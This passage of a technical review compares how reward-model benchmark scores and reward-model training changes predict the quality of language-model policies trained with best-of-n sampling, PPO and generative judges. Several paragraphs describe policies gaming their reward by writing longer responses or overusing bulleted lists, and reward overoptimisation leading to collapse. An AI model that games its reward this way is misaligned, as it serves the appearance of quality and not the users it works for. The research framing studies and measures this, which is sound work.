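They then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on ArenaHard after an adjustment for style, which tries to remove the effect of features such as length. It also scored about 3 points higher on a competition mathematics test than the policy trained with the smallest, but the choice of reward model changed coding scores by less than a point. The policy trained with the smallest reward model had a much better ArenaHard score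 without the style adjustment than with it, because it had been raising its reward by writing longer responses, as the training curves showed.

The smallest reward model was also much harder to use. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 350. Changing how the loss averaged over words and squeezing the rewards into a fixed range moved the best checkpoint to step 950 and raised its ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. In a separate run with a different policy, training with the largest reward model required neither these measures nor a KL penalty, and the policy scored slightly higher on ArenaHard without them.

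So a few points on a nearly saturated benchmark can matter, at least when they come from a difference in size. Wang and colleagues still warn against choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score alone. In their experience, low-scoring reward models usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't necessarily lead to the best policy.

### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Benchmark scores are a much better predictor of best-of-n performance. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tasks. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result was 0.87.

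This is partly because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation with best-of-16 was 0.72, and it fell to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring one. But best-of-n is also very similar to the benchmark, because in both a reward model has to pick the best of a few ordinary responses, and only the ranking matters. The best of 16 stays close to the original policy, so the reward model rarely has to judge anything unusual. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, and it can take the policy much further from the original.

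The Llama-based reward models gave the best results of the 17 in best-of-16 but, apart from two of the three trained on flipped labels, the worst in PPO. The best-of-16 responses were all written by Tulu, and the Llama-based reward models chose among them better than the matched ones did. This makes it less likely that the lineage effect comes from an inability to judge Tulu's writing, even though reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. The poor PPO results must come from something that best-of-n doesn't involve. Three guesses are the sizes of the score gaps, the unfamiliar responses that the policy produces later in training, and the extra network that PPO uses to predict scores, which developers often initialise from the reward model.

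*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same split. Three reward models built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did about equally well in best-of-n, as judged by a larger reward model. When each was used to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, two soon made the policy worse.

### Can a better test predict more?

Ranking accuracy might predict PPO results better if the test were changed, and Wen and colleagues tried several changes. One was to measure accuracy on responses written by the policy itself rather than by a mixture of other models. The rank correlation with PPO results rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

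The quality of the responses in each comparison mattered more. The most informative comparisons for best-of-n were between middling and poor responses, but for PPO they were between very good and middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the reward model has to tell good responses from better ones. Using five responses per prompt instead of two also helped a little, but for PPO the advantage mostly disappeared when Wen and colleagues kept the number of human comparisons fixed.

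Testing a reward model on the same subject as the downstream task helped predict results only for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO because they all update the same network.

Another approach is to weight some errors more than others. Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some hardly affect training. The paper's versions of accuracy that account for this usually correlate better with the trained policy's quality, though the correlation can still be weak.

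Lai and colleagues propose giving a judge credit only for verdicts that are right for the right reason. In their experiments, this fidelity score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the average quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Those figures depend heavily on RRM-32B, the judge whose policy collapsed. For the other six judges, whose policies all improved, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy therefore appears to have some predictive value, and with only six judges, fidelity's advantage could easily be due to chance.

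Studies of this question often use small samples. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models recognise what an individual user wants. Ma and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of six reward models with the quality of the policies trained with them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. Two random rankings of six models would show a correlation of 0.37 or stronger, in either direction, about half the time, so these results are weak evidence for the paper's claim that its benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

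### How the experiments fit together

The results conflict less than they seem to. The nine matched reward models of Malik and colleagues trained equally good policies despite having very different scores, so they aren't evidence that similar scores lead to similar quality. These reward models shared a lineage and much of their training data. The counterexamples show that equal scores don't guarantee equally good policies. A benchmark that detects broken reward models but can't rank the rest would produce both results.

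This also helps explain why Wen and colleagues found a moderate correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results, while the matched reward models showed none. Their ten reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong. Malik and colleagues also made their three worst reward models by flipping labels, and among those three, the lower-scoring models produced worse policies.

It doesn't explain why equally accurate reward models led to such different results for Wen and colleagues, or why one of Lai and colleagues' policies collapsed. The experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

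| Experiment | Type of reward model | KL coefficient | Which policy counts | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Numerical score | 0.05 | Best checkpoint | Nine benchmark tasks |
| Wen and colleagues | Numerical score | 0 | Identical settings for every run | Another reward model's score |
| Lai and colleagues | Written judgement | None mentioned | Every stage of training | Eight benchmarks |

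The KL penalty is the most likely reason the policies differed less in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Both the theory and Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of reward model matters less when the penalty is stronger. This support is indirect, because none of the three experiments in the table compared the same reward models with and without a penalty. The coefficients also aren't strictly comparable, because reward models differ in the scale of their scores.

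Reporting only the best checkpoint hides any later decline. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, for example, the weaker judge produced the better final policy, but the more accurate judge may well have produced the better checkpoint at its peak. Malik and colleagues also took the best result over several training settings, which gives a weak reward model more chances to do well. It is unknown whether their nine matched policies would have diverged with longer training. Developers can select checkpoints in the same way only if they have a trustworthy measure of quality besides the reward.

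The measure of quality probably explains less. Training on preferences can't easily teach a policy new facts, which limits its gains on benchmark tasks but not its score from a reward model. But the nine tasks were sensitive enough to show the mismatched reward models falling several points behind, and Lai and colleagues saw a collapse on similar benchmarks.

The difference between numerical scores and written judgements is the least tested of these explanations. Lai and colleagues' judges gave only +1 or −1, so a policy gained as much from a narrow win for a bad reason as from a clear improvement. That may make superficial tricks more rewarding for the policy. But Wen and colleagues found large differences between equally accurate reward models that gave ordinary numerical scores, so written judgements can't be the whole explanation.

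## Does improving a reward model's generalisation improve the language model?

Improving a reward model often improves the language model trained on it, but the size of the reward model's gain poorly predicts the size of the language model's gain. In one experiment, a reward model gained 6.5 points on a benchmark, but the language model trained with it got slightly worse. In another, the reward model's overall accuracy stayed the same, but the language model's responses became 39% shorter.

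Off-the-shelf reward models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of generalisation. A cleaner test is to change one thing about how a reward model learns, keep the rest of the pipeline the same, and measure the resulting policies.

### Preserving what pretraining taught

A reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, and training signals that pass back through it can distort the representations that the network learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original word-predicting layer and training both layers together, with the loss

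$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{text}}$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the version that worked best, $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. Both layers use the same hidden states (the network's internal representation of a prompt and response), so those states have to remain useful for writing text as well as scoring it.

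Yang and colleagues derive the method from a form of pessimism. They start with a reward model that must fit the comparisons while limiting the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy could achieve under its scores. The final method drops the strict mathematical link between the scores and the text probabilities, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee anything about it.

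They trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. Ranking accuracy rose most on the two datasets that the models hadn't trained on:

| Test data | 40,000, ordinary | 40,000, regularised | 400,000, ordinary | 400,000, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, held out | 68.8% | 71.5% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
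| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 78.7% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

On unfamiliar data, adding the text loss helped more than training on ten times as many comparisons. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new output layer did much worse, scoring 63.8% on held-out Unified-Feedback data, so the representations need to change for the new task.

To test the effect on responses, Yang and colleagues trained new reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, an ordinary reward model built from Mistral 7B raised the gold score by about 0.5 points, and a regularised one raised it by about 1.5. With PPO, the gold score began to fall early in training under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under the regularised ones. The regularised models still did better when Yang and colleagues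 flipped a quarter of the training labels.

This is the strongest evidence among these experiments that better generalisation produces better responses. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a change in the size of the scores can't explain the result. The gold model may still overstate the method's benefit, because it was also built from Mistral 7B. A technique that preserves Mistral's representations might bring a reward model closer to this gold model than to human judgement. But reward models built from Gemma also improved, though by less.

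### Centring the scores

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward models' poor generalisation to growth in the size of their hidden states. A reward model computes its score by multiplying the hidden state by the weights of the output layer. Those weights hardly change in overall size during training, so the Bradley–Terry loss widens the gaps between scores partly by making the hidden states larger. How much they grow varies between responses, and less predictably on unfamiliar ones.

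Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of $B$ comparisons:

$$L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) + r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2$$

Averaged over random batches, this penalty pushes each pair's average score towards zero. Hong and colleagues describe it as a penalty on extreme scores, but if a preferred response scores +10 and the rejected one −10, the two cancel and add nothing to the penalty. Because it acts on the pair's average, it mostly fixes a constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores without changing how the responses rank. Any benefit therefore has to come from side effects on the rest of the network. The gradient that Hong and colleagues use to explain the method belongs to a different penalty, on the square of each individual score.

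The penalty helped in their controlled tests, whatever the mechanism. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models and tested them on responses from four others, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. The penalised models agreed best with ArmoRM on new prompts, on new responses, and when both were new. A loss designed to push scores further apart did worse than the ordinary loss, as their explanation predicts. They then used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each of two 3-billion-parameter reward models. The policy's gold-standard score stopped rising halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

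The result was less clear with larger reward models and no gold model. Hong and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired correct and wrong responses. In the hard pairs, the correct response is plain and the wrong one has more detail or formatting. In the easy pairs, the correct response has the extra detail or formatting.

| | Ordinary | Penalised |
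|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 88.4% | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 8.41% | 9.02% |
| Average length of the policy's responses (characters) | 2,180 | 1,337 |

The paper's headline 7% gain in win rate is relative. The absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which could easily be noise. The drop in response length is much too large to be noise. The penalised reward model seems to have relied less on style, which made it better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones. The policy trained with it wrote shorter responses that judges rated about as highly.

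Hong and colleagues note that, in earlier work with RM-Bench, accuracy on hard pairs correlated best with the quality of trained policies, while accuracy on easy pairs had almost no correlation with it. An overall score can therefore hide an improvement that matters. The comparison isn't fully controlled, though, because the ordinary reward model was a published one trained by another team, perhaps with different settings.

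### Comparing responses that share an opening

Developers can also improve a reward model by changing its training data. Normally, a language model writes the responses to be compared independently of each other. Qiu and colleagues had the model write them as a tree. It wrote an opening, continued it in two ways, and split each continuation again, producing up to eight complete responses per prompt. In one of their examples, two recipes for a strawberry smoothie list the same ingredients and differ only in the instructions, so a preference between them is evidence about the instructions.

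Their theory of reward uncertainty predicts that trees help when the task is very varied and comparisons are scarce. The predicted advantage grows like log n / log log n for n comparisons. That ratio is about 4 for 20,000 comparisons, but the theory leaves out constant factors, so the real advantage could be smaller or larger. When responses are already closely linked, the theory can predict that independent responses work better.

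For each of three tasks, Qiu and colleagues collected about 20,000 comparisons of each kind, trained reward models on them, and used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies. GPT-4 preferred the policies from tree-structured data 65% of the time on average:

| Task | Win rate of tree-structured data | Change in length of the compared responses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% | −15% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 63% | −13% |
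| Summarising dialogues | 58% | +16% |

Response length, shown in the last column, may also explain the differences. The tree-structured data contained shorter responses in the two tasks where it helped most, and GPT-4, which both labelled the comparisons and judged the policies, had instructions to watch for verbose answers. But three tasks are too few to show that length caused the differences, and the column gives the lengths of the training responses, not the policies' own. The sampling temperature also differed (higher temperatures give more varied text). Qiu and colleagues drew independent responses at 1.2, while the trees started at 1.4 and became less random with depth.

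The mathematics result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments. The policy answered 51% of test questions correctly with tree-structured data and 43% with independent responses, compared with 36% before PPO. Better answers in the training data don't explain the advantage of tree-structured data, since the independent responses were correct slightly more often. But Qiu and colleagues evaluated the reward models only by the policies they produced, so the experiment shows that the data helped but not how much more accurate the reward model became.

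### Retraining on the policy's own responses

In the AlpacaFarm benchmark, PPO more than doubled the length of a policy's responses, making them very different from those in the reward model's training data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) updated the reward model without collecting new human labels. They trained a reward model and a policy as usual, retrained the reward model using that policy's responses, and then used the retrained model to train a new policy.

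Their better method generates its own comparisons. The policy writes ten responses to an instruction, and another procedure groups those that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, its highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a random response from another group becomes the rejected one. For example, if seven of the ten responses to the question about the South African president name Ramaphosa and three name Zuma, the reward model trains on a comparison that favours Ramaphosa. If seven had named Zuma, the comparison would have favoured Zuma. The method can therefore correct mistakes the policy makes occasionally, but it will reinforce common ones.

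Another version, which creates no comparisons, trains the reward model to represent what two responses to the same instruction have in common and to ignore the rest. This aim is odd because the reward model has to tell such responses apart. This version helped slightly less.

Lang and colleagues tested both with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, measuring how often judges preferred the policy's responses to those of an older OpenAI model:

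| Method | AlpacaFarm, simulated judges | AlpacaFarm, human judges | LLMBar | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Shared representations | 49.1% | 56.5% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Generated comparisons | 50.2% | 57.4% | 50.5% | 62.5% |

Every result improved, but AlpacaFarm has 805 instructions, so each win rate on it has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the other two benchmarks are much smaller. Lang and colleagues also took the AlpacaFarm figures for ordinary PPO from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up could explain part of the gain.

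The retrained reward models may also have changed the format of the responses. In an example about organising clothes drawers, ordinary PPO produced a paragraph, while both new policies produced bulleted lists. A single example can't show how common this was, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained on many different reward models overused lists. Generating comparisons from a policy that already overuses lists wouldn't correct the problem.

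### Training judges on their reasons

The clearest null result comes from generative judges. After finding that two equally accurate judges could lead to very different policies, Lai and colleagues trained judges from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one version, the judge earned a reward of 1 whenever it picked the right response. In the other, its explanation also had to match the decisive reason in a reference explanation by Gemini 3 Pro. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the match during training.

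Lai and colleagues then used each judge, with identical settings, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks. In this table, fidelity is the share of RewardBench 2 comparisons that a judge got right for the right reason:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 82.7% | 62.4% | 58.1 |
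| 8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 87.9% | 70.2% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 62.5% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 78.5% | 61.7 |

Training the 8B judge on verdicts cut its errors on RewardBench 2 by more than a third, but the policy's average score fell by half a point. Much of the judge's improvement may have been specific to RewardBench 2, because its accuracy didn't change on HelpSteer3 and rose by only 1.5 points on PPE-Preference.

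The average combines larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. With the verdict-trained judge, the policy did better on all three tests of general conversation, including a gain of 6.5 points on Arena-Hard. It did worse on mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. So the judge did change the policy, and improved it at the kind of task reward models are mostly used for.

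Adding explanations to the judge's training data raised the policy's average score by 2.1 points with the 8B judge and 2.3 with the 14B judge. Lai and colleagues attribute this to fidelity, but their other results fit that account less well. Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity by 4 to 8 points on all three benchmarks, yet the policy's average still rose slightly. The reference explanations also contained information from a much stronger model, which the verdict-trained judges never received. That information might have helped even if the quality of a judge's reasoning was not especially important.

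### How the gains compare

Three of the studies measured both the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses, though on different scales:

| Change | Reward model's accuracy | Quality of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Text loss, 7B (Yang and colleagues) | +10.2 points on RewardBench | +1.0 in gold score |
| Score penalty, 8B (Hong and colleagues) | +0.1 on RM-Bench | +0.6 points in win rate |
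| Verdict training, 8B (Lai and colleagues) | +6.5 on RewardBench 2 | −0.5 in benchmark average |
| Adding reasons, 8B (Lai and colleagues) | +0.6 on RewardBench 2 | +2.1 in benchmark average |
| Verdict training, 14B (Lai and colleagues) | +0.2 on RewardBench 2 | +0.3 in benchmark average |
| Adding reasons, 14B (Lai and colleagues) | +3.9 on RewardBench 2 | +2.3 in benchmark average |

Yang and colleagues trained separate reward models for the two tests, using 40,000 comparisons for accuracy and 20,000 for best-of-n.

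Gains in the reward model do not translate into gains in the policy at a consistent rate. Even within the experiments of Lai and colleagues, which all use the same scales, the largest gain in accuracy came with the only fall in the policy's average. The largest improvement overall came from Yang and colleagues, who combined scarce training data with strong optimisation. Their ordinary reward models were already being overoptimised, so a better one could prevent a lot of harm. A reward model with the same advantage might have made little difference under weaker optimisation, such as n = 4. This is an inference from how overoptimisation usually develops, since none of these studies varied the reward model's improvement and the strength of optimisation together.

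### What else the improvements changed

A new training method can alter a reward model's scores in ways unrelated to generalisation. If it shrinks the gaps between scores, it acts like a larger KL coefficient, and the policy's gold score may stay higher only because training has moved the policy less. This is a concern for Hong and colleagues' smaller experiment, where the policy's KL divergence jumped early in training with the ordinary reward model but grew steadily alongside the reward with the penalised one. Tuning the KL coefficient separately for each reward model, or comparing policies at equal KL divergence, would separate this effect from that of better generalisation.

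Lai and colleagues' judges all gave rewards on the same scale, +1 or −1, but the variance of those rewards could still differ. A judge that picks the policy's response over the fixed comparison response half the time gives rewards with a variance of 1, while one that picks it a tenth of the time gives a variance of 0.36. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the rewards for a policy's likely responses barely vary, however accurately they rank those responses, so the judge that picks the policy's response more often might produce a better policy in the same number of steps.

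In several of these experiments, the final judges also share preferences with the reward models. Where answers can be checked, the evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues' policy gained 8 points in mathematics. Lai and colleagues trained policies with reason-trained judges, and these policies scored slightly lower on competition mathematics than before training. Nearly all of their improvement came from conversation tests that language models grade.

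Only Lang and colleagues had people judge the finished policies. Their better method gained 3.4 points when simulated annotators supplied the training labels and judged the results, and 2.3 points when people did both.
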